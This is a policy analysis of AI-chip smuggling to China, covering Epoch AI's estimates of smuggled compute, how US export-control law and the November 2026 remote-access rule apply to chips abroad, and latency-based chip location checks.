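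FDD concludes from the Supermicro indictment that the industry has failed to police itself. It wants stricter due-diligence laws, and limits on Chinese firms' access to American AI chips wherever those firms are. The evidence supports stricter due-diligence laws better than it supports FDD's conclusion. Supermicro's compliance staff noticed the suspicious orders and tried to stop them, and the seller in the Thai case succeeded. Supermicro allegedly lacked a compliance team that its sales executives could not overrule. A law could require that independence and have someone outside the sales department choose the auditor.

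Prosecution comes too late to replace such checks. The alleged Supermicro scheme began around October 2023, and the charges came almost two and a half years later. A lawyer who spoke to Gerut said that most of these investigations take years. Prison sentences may discourage other brokers, but by the time a broker is sentenced, the Chinese customer has had the servers for much of their working life.

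## How many chips have been smuggled to China

Any estimate of the total smuggled to China has to include a guess about undetected shipments. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) gives the most detailed public estimate, with a median of 660,000 H100e smuggled into China by the end of 2025. That would be roughly a third of all the AI compute in the country. The true number of smuggled H100e could easily be half or double the median estimate.

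Epoch AI estimates the number of chips smuggled to China in two ways, first from alleged diversions outside China and then from the resale market inside it. Both methods estimate the same flow, because every smuggled chip leaves the legitimate supply chain and reaches someone in China.

### How the simulation works

Both routes depend on uncertain numbers, so Epoch AI uses a Monte Carlo simulation. The researchers choose a range for each number and decide which values in it are more likely. A computer draws one value at random from each range, calculates the total, and repeats this many times. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a similar estimate from the newsletter ChinaTalk, used 200,000 rounds.

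The median is the total that half the rounds exceed. The 90% interval is the range left after removing the lowest 5% and the highest 5% of totals. If the chosen ranges are right, the true total has a 90% chance of being inside this interval. But the ranges are mostly judgements, and the interval does not account for errors in them.

### From alleged diversions to a total

Epoch AI lists 12 reported smuggling cases from 2024 and 2025, taken from indictments and news investigations, and excludes attempts known to have failed. The cases involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100 equivalents. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases make up almost 90% of the H100-equivalent total, so it depends heavily on two disputed cases.

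The raw total needs two corrections. Some allegations are false or exaggerated, and some smuggling never comes to light:

total smuggled = alleged amount × share of it that is accurate ÷ share of smuggling detected

Epoch AI assumes about 80% of the alleged amount is accurate. The table applies that figure at several detection rates. The last column reduces the two largest cases before applying the 80%, as explained below.

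| Detection rate | All 282,000 H100e counted | Two largest cases reduced |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 282,000 | 191,000 |
| 60% | 376,000 | 255,000 |
| 25% | 902,000 | 612,000 |
| 10% | 2,256,000 | 1,530,000 |

The estimate depends most on the detection rate, which nobody has measured. Epoch AI bases its figure partly on the detection rates it cites for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It expects smuggled chips to be easier to detect than some other illicit goods because catching a repeat offender can expose earlier shipments. That is reasonable, but a company with help from a government might hide its purchases better than a tax evader hides income. A rate as low as 10% seems doubtful because, if all the allegations were counted, it would mean that more than a tenth of the world's AI compute had been smuggled. A loss that large would be hard to overlook.

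The published method gives two different ranges for the detection rate. The main text has a 90% interval of 10% to 80% with a median of 25%, while a note has 10% to 60% with a median of 24.5%. Both ranges start at 10%, so the discrepancy mostly affects the low end of the smuggling estimate, which corresponds to high detection rates.

The full simulation's median for this route is about 530,000 H100e, well below the 902,000 in the table. The main reason is that Epoch AI allows for the possibility that some of the hardware in the two largest cases never reached China. Its ranges are $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion worth of Supermicro servers and zero to 50,000 Megaspeed chips. Using the middle of each range reduces the alleged total from 282,000 H100e to about 191,000. With 80% accuracy and 25% detection, the estimate is then 612,000 H100e. A detection rate of 29% would account for the remaining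 difference.

Newer evidence could reduce the Megaspeed figure further. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that Nvidia now says it has identified "substantially" all of Megaspeed's chips. If none of them went to China, the estimate of 612,000 smuggled chips would fall to about 434,000. But Grunewald also reports that two of the eight data-centre operators Nvidia said it had visited denied having Megaspeed's servers, so removing Megaspeed from the estimate would be premature.

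### From sellers in China to a total

Chinese law does not forbid the sale of chips that the United States has restricted, so dealers can advertise them and talk to journalists. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in July 2024, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops a month later. Epoch AI estimates the scale of smuggling by multiplying the number of sellers by the number of chips each sells in a year.

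For 2024, the model assumes 38 to 150 dealers, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips. Taking roughly the geometric mean of each range, 75 dealers selling 1,560 chips each would sell about 117,000 chips. The model also assumes that dealers handle about 82% of the trade, because some Chinese companies import chips without one. Dividing by 0.82 raises the total to about 143,000 chips. A simulation tends to give a higher figure because one very large dealer raises the total more than several small ones lower it.

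The ranges for 2025 are wider. Epoch AI assumes 20 to 200 sellers because fewer journalists counted them that year. It also allows for much larger sellers between April and July, when the United States had blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 to China. The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion of restricted chips reached China in those months, almost $400 million of it through one company.

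Sales per dealer are the weakest part of this calculation, since the top of the range is nearly 60 times the bottom. Much of the evidence comes from what dealers told reporters. One dealer described orders of 200 to 300 chips, and another described a single order of 2,000. Dealers may exaggerate to attract customers, and two dealers may offer the same stock.

Online listings provide some further evidence. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (CNAS, 2025) reports 57 listings for restricted servers and 75 for individual GPU cards on three Chinese websites. Where sellers gave quantities, server listings averaged about 1,200 GPUs and card listings about 400. Applying those averages to all 132 listings gives about 98,000 GPUs. CNAS warns that some of the listings are probably fake and that the largest deals are unlikely to appear online. The listings are weak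 evidence of how many chips have been smuggled, and CNAS treats them mainly as evidence that a market exists.

### Combining the two routes

| Route | Median, H100e through 2025 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion | about 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Resale | about 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | about 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The combined median is closer to the resale figure, although Epoch AI gives more weight to diversion. This is because Epoch AI averages individual draws from the two routes, and both distributions have a long tail of very high values. A very high draw from either route raises the average a lot, while a low draw lowers it less because it cannot go below zero.

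Averaging also narrows the interval, because an extreme draw from one route is usually averaged with an ordinary draw from the other. That would be justified if the errors in the two routes were unrelated, but both rely partly on the same news investigations, so the real uncertainty is probably greater than the combined interval suggests. Epoch AI calls it "almost certain" that the total exceeds 300,000 H100e, which is slightly more confident than its interval allows.

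The smuggled share of China's compute is just as uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that the alleged 282,000 H100e equals about a quarter of the compute China bought legally or made itself, which implies about 1.1 million H100e from those sources. Smuggled chips would then make up 20% of the compute inside China at the bottom of the interval, 37% at the median and 59% at the top.

At the median estimate, smuggled chips would be about 3% of the world's AI compute. Nvidia calls smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. That is a fair description of their share of world supply, but not of their share of China's supply, which would be a third.

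### Comparison with CNAS and ChinaTalk

CNAS's median estimate is that about 140,000 chips were smuggled to China in 2024. It modelled smuggling through shell companies that buy small lots from resellers and through front cloud companies that buy in bulk. ChinaTalk estimated 312,000 H100-equivalents (H100e) for 2025 and 452,000 H100e in total. These figures cover different periods and use different units, so they can't be compared directly. Epoch AI calculated the figures below, with 90% intervals in brackets.

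| | Earlier estimate | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | CNAS: 136,000 (17,000 to 772,000) | 169,000 (66,000 to 440,000) |
| Chips, 2025 | ChinaTalk: 216,000 (123,000 to 388,000) | 280,000 (110,000 to 751,000) |
| H100e, 2024 | CNAS: 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) |
| H100e, 2025 | ChinaTalk: 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000) | 480,000 (189,000 to 1.29 million) |
| H100e, total | ChinaTalk: 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.59 million) |

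Epoch AI's chip counts are 24% higher than the earlier estimate for 2024 and 30% higher for 2025. The gap is larger in H100e, at about 54% in both years, because Epoch AI assumes smugglers moved a more powerful mix of chips. For 2024, it assumes H100s and H200s made up about 83% of the total, compared with 67% in the CNAS model. For 2025, it assumes about half were Blackwells.

The 452,000 total also contains a small error. ChinaTalk added the 140,000 chips from CNAS to its own 312,000 H100e as if each chip were an H100. But about a third of the chips in the CNAS model were older A100s, which have less than a third of an H100's compute. Converting the CNAS chips to 103,000 H100e lowers the total to 415,000.

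Each median lies well inside the other estimates' intervals, but this is weak confirmation because the estimates share sources and methods. Epoch AI took its ranges for sellers and sales in 2024 from CNAS and received feedback from the people behind both earlier estimates. ChinaTalk used the CNAS figure for 2024 and ran a similar simulation for 2025. All three also rely on the same few news investigations. If dealers exaggerated their sales to reporters in 2024, all three estimates are probably too high.

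The estimates have also changed with new evidence. In October 2023, the CNAS researchers gave a concerted smuggling effort a 50% chance of moving more than 12,500 chips in 2024. Their later median for the same year was 11 times as high. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e when the Supermicro charges became public.

### Evidence since April 2026

Customs data offer a more independent check. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares Chinese and Malaysian customs records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. This mismatch is consistent with smuggling, because smugglers would have a reason to mislead Malaysian customs but much less reason to mislead Chinese customs. At the price per H100e implied by the Supermicro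 allegations, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100e.

The gap may also have innocent causes. For example, Malaysia could have recorded some servers as exports to Hong Kong while China recorded their origin as Malaysia. Still, the evidence doesn't depend on dealers or the detection rate, and it covers only one route.

Other recent figures suggest that the April median may be too low:

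- Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, put the amount of restricted Nvidia hardware that ended up in China at more than 1.5 gigawatts. If it were all H100s in servers that draw 10 kilowatts for eight GPUs, that would be about 1.2 million H100e. Newer chips do more work per watt, so the compute could be higher, but it would be lower if the figure includes power for cooling.
- Grunewald cites a report in The Information that one network moved about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips into China. This exceeds the 157,000 chips in all 12 of Epoch AI's cases together. The claim comes from two unnamed people, and some of the chips may be the same ones that Megaspeed bought.
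- The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, estimated in October that smuggled chips provide about 22% of Chinese AI companies' compute, according to 정 (2026), in *中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상*. IFP expects those companies to have 4.6 million H100e at the end of 2026. If the 22% applies to that total, about 1 million H100e is smuggled.

The IFP figure covers an extra year, so it is compatible with 660,000 H100e at the end of 2025. The 240,000 chips would be harder to reconcile with the April estimate if they were a separate flow. But adding them to the alleged cases and dividing the total by the same 25% detection rate would be wrong, because finding a very large network would also mean that investigators had detected a larger share of the trade than before.

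### Chips abroad and other omissions

The largest omission from counts of smuggled chips is the compute that Chinese companies rent in other countries, a practice that American rules generally allowed until November 2026. ChinaTalk estimates this rented compute at about 1.03 million H100e (range 600,000 to 1.8 million), more than twice its estimate for smuggled chips. A count of smuggled chips is therefore a poor measure of how much restricted hardware Chinese developers can use.

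The smuggled share also depends on whether rented chips are counted. In ChinaTalk's figures, smuggled chips provide 16% of all the compute available to Chinese companies, but 25% of the compute inside China. IFP's figure of 22% counts rented chips, which it estimates are 24% of the total. Without them, the smuggled share would be about 29%, not far from Epoch AI's figure of one third.

The smuggling estimates also leave out the dies that TSMC made for Huawei, which ChinaTalk counts as domestic production. CNAS calculates that two million of those dies would yield about 750,000 Ascend 910Cs, since a quarter of the dies would be lost in packaging and each chip uses two. Those chips would equal roughly 570,000 H100e, not far below Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggled chips.

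Finally, a total in H100e counts a chip in a box of 12 the same as one in a working cluster of 10,000. Many of the dealers in the Wall Street Journal's investigation had only dozens of chips to sell. A university can use a few dozen chips, but a company training a frontier model would have to buy many such batches, then connect and maintain the chips without Nvidia's help. According to ChinaTalk, it is unclear how much of the smuggled compute is usable in large clusters.

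## How export licensing follows chips across borders

A dealer in Malaysia who sells an Nvidia server to a customer in China can break American law even if neither the dealer nor the server has ever been in the United States. The United States claims authority over the chips inside the server wherever they go, but in practice it can enforce that claim only with help from companies and governments that have a reason to cooperate.

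### How American law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

The legal basis is the foreign direct product rule. It applies American export law to a product made abroad if the product, or the main equipment in the factory that made it, is the direct result of certain American technology or software. The version for AI chips applies to products powerful enough to be on BIS's control list. TSMC uses American machines and nearly all chip designers use American software, so the rule covers practically every advanced accelerator, even if it contains no American parts.

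The United States used an earlier version of the rule in 2020 to stop TSMC from making chips for Huawei. TSMC complied because it depends on American machines, spare parts and software, which the US government could have cut off.

American law covers exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and in-country transfers, which are changes of user or use within one foreign country. Sending a server from Taiwan to Malaysia is a reexport. If the Malaysian buyer later sells it to another company in Malaysia, that sale is an in-country transfer.

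A chip that falls under American law doesn't always need a licence. BIS can attach the requirement to any of three things:

- the destination, such as China or, since November 2026, Malaysia;
- the headquarters of the buyer or its ultimate parent, so that a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary counts as Chinese;
- the use, such as a data centre that rents computing power to Chinese companies.

An exporter has to check all three. The destination is the easiest to check, and the use is the hardest because it can change at any time after delivery.

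### Total processing performance

The rules measure a chip's power by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the operation

A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is its speed on dense operations, in trillions per second, multiplied by the bit length of those operations. If the chip supports several bit lengths, the highest result counts. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. It is half as fast with 16-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP (989.5 × 16). Multiplying by the bit length stops a seller from making a chip look weaker by quoting its speed on longer numbers.

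A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more is on the strictest part of the control list. The H100's TPP is more than three times that. But TPP leaves out memory, which often limits how fast a chip can run a trained model. Nvidia's H20, the chip it made for China, has a TPP of 2,368 but more memory than an H100, so it is much more useful for serving users than its TPP suggests.

### The rules from 2022 to 2025

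BIS issued the first controls on October 7, 2022, and amended them a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The original rule covered chips that were both powerful and able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia responded by selling China the H800, which matched the H100's TPP but had slower links. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

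The 2023 amendments dropped the link-speed test, which ended H800 sales to China. They also covered chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 if their circuitry was dense enough, to stop companies getting around the limit by combining several small chips. The amendments extended the licence requirement to more destinations, including the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia.

In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security added foreign direct product rules for chipmaking equipment and began to control high-bandwidth memory (HBM). CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* cites Dylan Patel's estimate that HBM makes up roughly half the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip.

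In the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued its most ambitious rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (the AI Diffusion Rule), which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. Close allies would have had broad exemptions, and most other countries a default limit of about 50,000 H100s each (790 million TPP) through 2027. The rule also controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models. Companies and partner governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule.

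### H200 sales to China

In January 2026 the United States relaxed its policy on exporting finished chips to China. BIS had normally refused licences for chips like the H200. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS now reviews applications case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 qualifies easily for this review, with the same TPP as the H100 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X barely qualifies, with a TPP of about 20,900, and Nvidia's Blackwell chips are too powerful to qualify.

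The seller must certify that the sales won't delay any American customer's order or take foundry capacity from chips for American users. Shipments of a product to China also can't exceed 50% of the number shipped for use in the United States.

The new policy applies only to exports from the United States, so a chip made in Taiwan must pass through an American laboratory before it goes to China. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial interest in the sale. It checks that the chips perform as the application describes, but it may test a sample instead of every chip. Testing would reveal whether a seller had shipped something more powerful than an H200, but not what happens to the chips in China.

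The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relies on written certifications to track who uses the exported chips remotely. The Chinese buyer must screen its remote users, and the licence application must list any that are based or headquartered in China, Russia or several other countries. BIS may check the certifications by any method it chooses, but American officials can't inspect a data centre in China without the Chinese government's cooperation.

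The rule could provide China with more compute than several years of smuggling. IFP (2026) estimated in March that it could allow up to one million chip exports, mostly H200s, or about a million H100e. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100e had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. China's government would also have to let the exported chips in.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) concluded that the United States was sending mixed signals about its aims by reopening a route for H200 exports just as Congress was taking more interest in restricting remote access.

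### Chinese-owned companies abroad

The unenforced AI Diffusion Rule left a gap, or at least the appearance of one, in the controls on chip exports to Chinese-owned companies outside China. Since November 17, 2023, exporting advanced chips to a company with a Chinese parent had required a licence, even if the company was in a country where none was otherwise needed. The AI Diffusion Rule moved this requirement into a new worldwide one. When BIS announced that it would not enforce the new requirement, exporters could argue that the older one had lapsed too.

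BIS rejected that argument a year later in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on May 31. It said its promise not to enforce the worldwide requirement had never covered companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or another country under an American arms embargo. BIS's January rule supports this reading, because it kept the presumption that BIS would refuse licence applications for Chinese-owned firms outside China. A Chinese company could therefore find it easier to get a licence for H200s in Shanghai than in Kuala Lumpur.

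Chinese AI companies may have benefited from the uncertainty. Quartz (2026) reports that the question was whether they had used subsidiaries in countries like Malaysia to buy Blackwell chips without the required licences. BIS did not tell legitimate data-centre operators to stop using chips they already had, so any company that had benefited could keep its hardware running, at least until further notice.

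### The November 2026 rule

The guidance dealt with Chinese companies that bought chips abroad, but most of those that needed foreign compute could rent it instead. BIS had concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing cloud computing was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). That matters for AI chips because, unlike missiles, they can be used by someone in another country, as the AI policy researcher Lennart Heim explained in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*.

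BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, narrows the ways foundries can show that a chip needs no licence, and adds two controls on finished chips. It uses "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" throughout, following an executive order.

One of these is based on destination. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. Buyers with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes this reporting as monthly. Microsoft can therefore keep expanding in Malaysia while a local competitor waits for a licence.

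The other control is based on use and applies to data centres in any foreign country. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that gives Chinese-headquartered customers access to more than 12,000,000 TPP. Customers from Macau and the other countries under an American arms embargo count too. BIS will consider each application on its merits. In H100s, the threshold is:

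12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

This is about 95 servers with eight GPUs each. Newer hardware reaches the limit with far fewer GPUs. A Rubin GPU has a TPP of at least 17,500 × 8 = 140,000, so 86 of them, or little more than one Vera Rubin rack, exceed the limit. Rubin is especially fast at 4-bit arithmetic, which could put even a single rack over the limit.

The limit still allows a customer to train a capable model. DeepSeek reported that training V3, a leading Chinese model of late 2024, took about 2.8 million H800 GPU-hours. A customer with 758 H800s could complete that training in about five months. Developers of frontier models now use far more computing power.

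The table shows how the changes affect a shipment of H100s from Taiwan to Malaysia. The last two rows assume that the buyer rents 1,000 of them, with a combined TPP of 15.8 million, to a Chinese company.

| Buyer in Malaysia | Before November 19, 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysian company, for its own use | No licence | Licence, because of the destination |
| American-owned company, for its own use | No licence | No licence, but the exporter must report |
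| Subsidiary of a Chinese company | Licence | Licence |
| Malaysian cloud company with a Chinese customer | Generally no licence | Licence, because of both destination and use |
| American cloud company with a Chinese customer | Generally no licence | Licence, because of the use |

BIS now takes a stricter view of some past arrangements. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls the agency's assertions about the legality of earlier deployments "significant but contestable".

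A company could try to get around the threshold by splitting its work among data centres, so the rule adds up the compute in linked data centres, which are sites networked to share work as a single system. A Chinese company could still rent 700 H100s at each of ten unconnected sites. It could use them to serve customers, because each site can run its own copy of a model, but it would struggle to train one large model across them. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rent roughly 1.03 million H100e abroad. Replacing that compute would take more than 1,350 such sites, so the limit should reduce the total substantially if data centres obey it.

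The exemption for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos people see, looks harder to police. BIS does not think these systems pose the same threat, but they run on the same GPUs as language models. A data-centre operator that rents out whole servers may not be able to tell which a customer is running, and the customer can switch between them.

The control covers data centres abroad, so it does not seem to apply to a Chinese company that rents chips in Texas, because those chips have not been exported. American authorities can at least investigate a data centre in Texas directly.

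### Enforcement outside the United States

A data centre that was already providing more than the threshold has until February 17, 2027 to get a licence or, in the rule's words, "face future export restrictions". The rule refers to future exports because BIS can't close a data centre in a country like Malaysia or seize its servers, but it can make it hard for the operator to buy more.

The rule also covers later changes of use, even by someone who was not involved in the original sale. If a Malaysian company starts renting its GPUs to a Chinese developer a year after delivery, BIS treats that as a transfer that needs a licence. This closes a legal gap, but enforcement still depends on someone noticing the new customer. The exporter is liable only for what it knew at the time of the sale, although "knowledge" in American export law includes awareness of a high probability. Suppliers therefore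 have little reason to keep checking on buyers after a sale, though they have good reason to question them beforehand.

BIS has few inspectors. In 2023, CNAS noted that one export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia. Congress gave BIS about $191 million for 2025 and $235 million for 2026 to fund controls on every kind of product, from machine tools to aircraft parts. The Southeast Asian company in the Supermicro case allegedly bought, over two years, servers worth more than ten times either year's budget. A larger budget would help, but inspectors also need the host government's permission to visit a site, and they can see only what is there that day. Location checks built into the chips, the subject of the Chip Security Act, are an attempt to compensate for this shortage of inspectors.

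Criminal law has similar limits. The United States can charge a broker in Taiwan or Thailand, but it can try him only if he travels or another government hands him over. Chang, the former Supermicro manager, still had not appeared in court months after prosecutors charged him. BIS can punish foreign companies more quickly by adding them to the Entity List. This threat is serious for a cloud company that wants Nvidia's next product, but it does little to deter the owner of a shell company, who can set up a new one in a day.

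Perhaps for this reason, the November rule also puts pressure on governments. BIS will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and may respond by restricting imports or lowering their status in the American export control system. These threats may persuade Malaysia or Thailand to investigate more cases. They could also make officials there less willing to share evidence of diversion, because their country might be penalized for it.

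It is also unclear who will interpret the new rule. The Treasury and the National Security Council ordered and wrote it themselves, according to BIS's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen this before. BIS will still have to answer exporters' questions and process their applications.

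### What other governments control

Other governments have their own export laws, and some of them control things that the United States could not easily stop alone.

| Government | What it controls itself | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | ASML's EUV machines, which it has never allowed ASML to sell to China, and since 2023 its better older-type machines | Older machines already in China keep working |
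| Japan | 23 types of chipmaking equipment, since July 2023 | Covers the tools, not finished accelerators |
| Taiwan | Exports of strategic high-tech goods; Huawei and SMIC have been on its restricted list since June 2025 | A front company may not be on the list |
| Malaysia | Exports and transit of American AI chips, which have needed a permit since July 2025 | Depends on companies declaring the chips |
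| Singapore | Goods on internationally agreed control lists, and fraud or false declarations | Does not consider itself bound to enforce other countries' unilateral controls |

The Dutch and Japanese controls are the most valuable to the US government because they cover machines that China can't yet make. Few companies sell these machines, which are very large, and many of the machines need the maker's engineers to keep them working. This makes a lithography machine much harder to smuggle unnoticed than a box of GPUs.

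The United States also has leverage over these allies. ASML's EUV machines use light sources from San Diego, so Washington could try to control the machines' export through American law if the Dutch government stopped doing so. But it has mostly preferred to reach agreement with its allies. The December 2024 rules exempted equipment from Japan, the Netherlands and other countries that could apply comparable controls. Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance* described those rules as coordinated with key partners and said Japan and the Netherlands would probably follow with further controls.

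Singapore's position explains why its prosecutors charged three men with fraud over the Dell and Supermicro servers. Lying to a supplier is a crime in Singapore, but breaking an American export rule is not necessarily one. Prosecutors could not use a fraud charge against a reseller who told the truth and shipped the servers anyway.

Malaysia's permit rule could be more useful because it gives Malaysian officers their own legal grounds to stop a shipment. It also requires exporters to give 30 days' notice. But the exporters who most need to be stopped won't apply for a permit, so the rule's effect depends on how often officers inspect shipments.

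### Whether the controls work

The controls could limit how much advanced AI China can train and run even if they don't stop China from building it, and the evidence suggests they do limit the quantity. IFP estimated that a million exported chips would give Chinese developers about four times as much compute as China's own factories could produce in 2026, which implies domestic production of about 250,000 H100 equivalents that year. By the end of November, Nvidia was shipping that much compute in Vera Rubin racks about every 12 days.

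IFP's production estimate dates from March and could be too low. But even if China's factories had made four times that amount, their output for the whole year would equal less than seven weeks of Nvidia's shipments. The gap also comes from lithography machines and HBM, the parts of the chain where the controls are strongest.

Chinese developers' behaviour also suggests that Huawei cannot sell them enough good accelerators, since they pay smugglers' prices and run their models in Malaysia. In October, IFP estimated that smuggled chips and chips rented abroad would provide 46% of their compute at the end of 2026. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

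The evidence on models is less favourable to the controls. In late 2026 the best Chinese models were only some months behind the best public American ones, so critics can reasonably ask what four years of restrictions have achieved. The gap is small partly because Chinese developers have had a lot of restricted hardware, including H800s they bought legally, smuggled chips and rented ones. Their progress is therefore better evidence that the controls leaked than that compute doesn't matter. Comparing the best models also doesn't show how many users each country's companies can serve or how many experiments they can run, and a chip shortage should hurt those most.

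A more serious objection is that the controls speed up China's efforts to replace American technology. Every accelerator that Nvidia can't sell in China is a potential sale for Huawei, which can put the revenue into better chips and software. Rhodium Group treats the strategy as a gamble for this reason. The effect is probably real but hard to separate from what China would have done anyway. Beijing set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the first AI chip controls. When Washington offered to license the H200, China did not rush to let it in, which suggests that more American chips would not persuade the government to stop developing its own. Huawei's extra revenue also can't quickly make up for the lack of EUV lithography machines.

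The cost of export restrictions to American companies varies from year to year. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge in early 2025 after the government restricted the H20, because it was left with chips and parts it had ordered for China. In 2026 foundry capacity has been so scarce that Nvidia could sell most chips elsewhere, so another customer often replaces a lost Chinese order. Lost orders would be harder to replace if supply caught up with demand.

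The rule has immediate costs for partners in Southeast Asia. A week after it took effect, Nvidia told manufacturers to stop sending servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026). It was unclear whether the halt was temporary. AIAIAI.FYI's *Nvidia pauses server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries* (2026) reports that banks stopped some of the financing and that one cloud executive complained of having no guidance on how to apply for a licence. By early December, SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion of delayed or cancelled AI cloud business, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Delayed business may come back, so the permanent loss could be much smaller.

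Some of this disruption is intended, because part of the cancelled business would have served Chinese customers. But the destination-based licences also apply to a Thai hospital or an Indonesian bank that has never had a Chinese customer. The control on use is better aimed, because it applies wherever the data centre is and affects only data centres with large Chinese customers. However, BIS can't easily see who those customers are, whereas requiring a licence for each shipment gives it a chance to ask. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to respond by training models in China and using data centres abroad to serve users. They would then need their scarce domestic and smuggled chips for training, and could spread the rest of the work among foreign sites that each stay below the threshold.

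## Checking where chips are and disabling them remotely

After a server ships, the seller and the government that licensed the export usually rely on paperwork or a visit to know where it is. In the Supermicro case, false leases and dummy servers allegedly defeated both checks. Some researchers and lawmakers therefore want chips to supply evidence of their location. Others would go further and build chips that stop working unless someone regularly renews their permission to run.

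### How response time limits distance

A location check by response time has three steps:

1. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, which is a random number it has never used before.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that it holds and sends the result back.
3. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.

The signature shows which chip replied, and because the number is new, nobody could have prepared the reply in advance. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

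d = ct/2

Here d is the maximum distance, c is the speed of light (about 300,000 kilometres per second) and t is the round-trip time. The formula divides by two because the signal travels out and back. If the reply takes 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 300,000 × 0.005 ÷ 2 = 750 km away.

The real distance is usually much shorter than this limit because light in optical fibre moves at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, cables rarely run straight, and the chip needs time to compute the signature. Each millisecond of delay adds 150 km to the limit. Delays can only make a chip seem farther away than it is, so a fast reply is strong evidence that the chip is nearby, but a slow reply is almost useless for locating it.

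The method is therefore good at ruling out distant places. Singapore is about 2,000 km from Hainan, the nearest Chinese province. If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 13 milliseconds, it can't be in Hainan or anywhere farther north. Vietnam is harder because Hanoi is within 150 km of the Chinese border, so a server there would need a reply in less than a millisecond to rule out China.

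Delay measurements can place a chip within a region, but not at a specific building, even when several servers are used. A circle with a radius of 750 km covers almost 1.8 million square kilometres, and the chip could be anywhere inside it. Using several servers narrows the area to the overlap of their circles. CNAS considers the imprecision an advantage because the check can confirm that a chip is outside China without revealing exactly where it is or what it is computing.

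### What a location check needs

The most important requirement is a secure key. The check locates the key, so it locates the chip only if the key can't leave it. Many accelerators already have protected keys, but CNAS warns that designers of commercial security features don't usually plan for a well-funded attacker with physical access to the hardware. It thinks these features need considerable hardening before they are used for this purpose.

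The servers have to be trustworthy too, with accurate clocks and locations that the operator has verified. They also have to be close to the chips, so a worldwide system would need servers in many countries.

Finally, the chip has to be in regular contact. A chip that never replies may be in China, or it may be in a warehouse, under repair or on a network that its owner keeps offline for security. Suppose a seller has exported 100,000 chips, 500 of them are in China and never reply, and 2% of the others are silent for ordinary reasons. The seller would have about 2,500 silent chips to investigate. Only a fifth of them would be in China, but that is still a far better list to work from than the original 100,000.

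Such a list would have helped investigators look for Megaspeed's unaccounted-for GPUs. The check would also expose replicas like those in the Supermicro case, because a dummy server with a copied serial number has no key to sign with.

Location checks don't show who is using a chip, though, so a Malaysian data centre that rents its GPUs to a Chinese developer would pass them. The checks would also have little effect on chips already smuggled into China, since their owners have no reason to take part.

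### Satellites, inspectors and trackers

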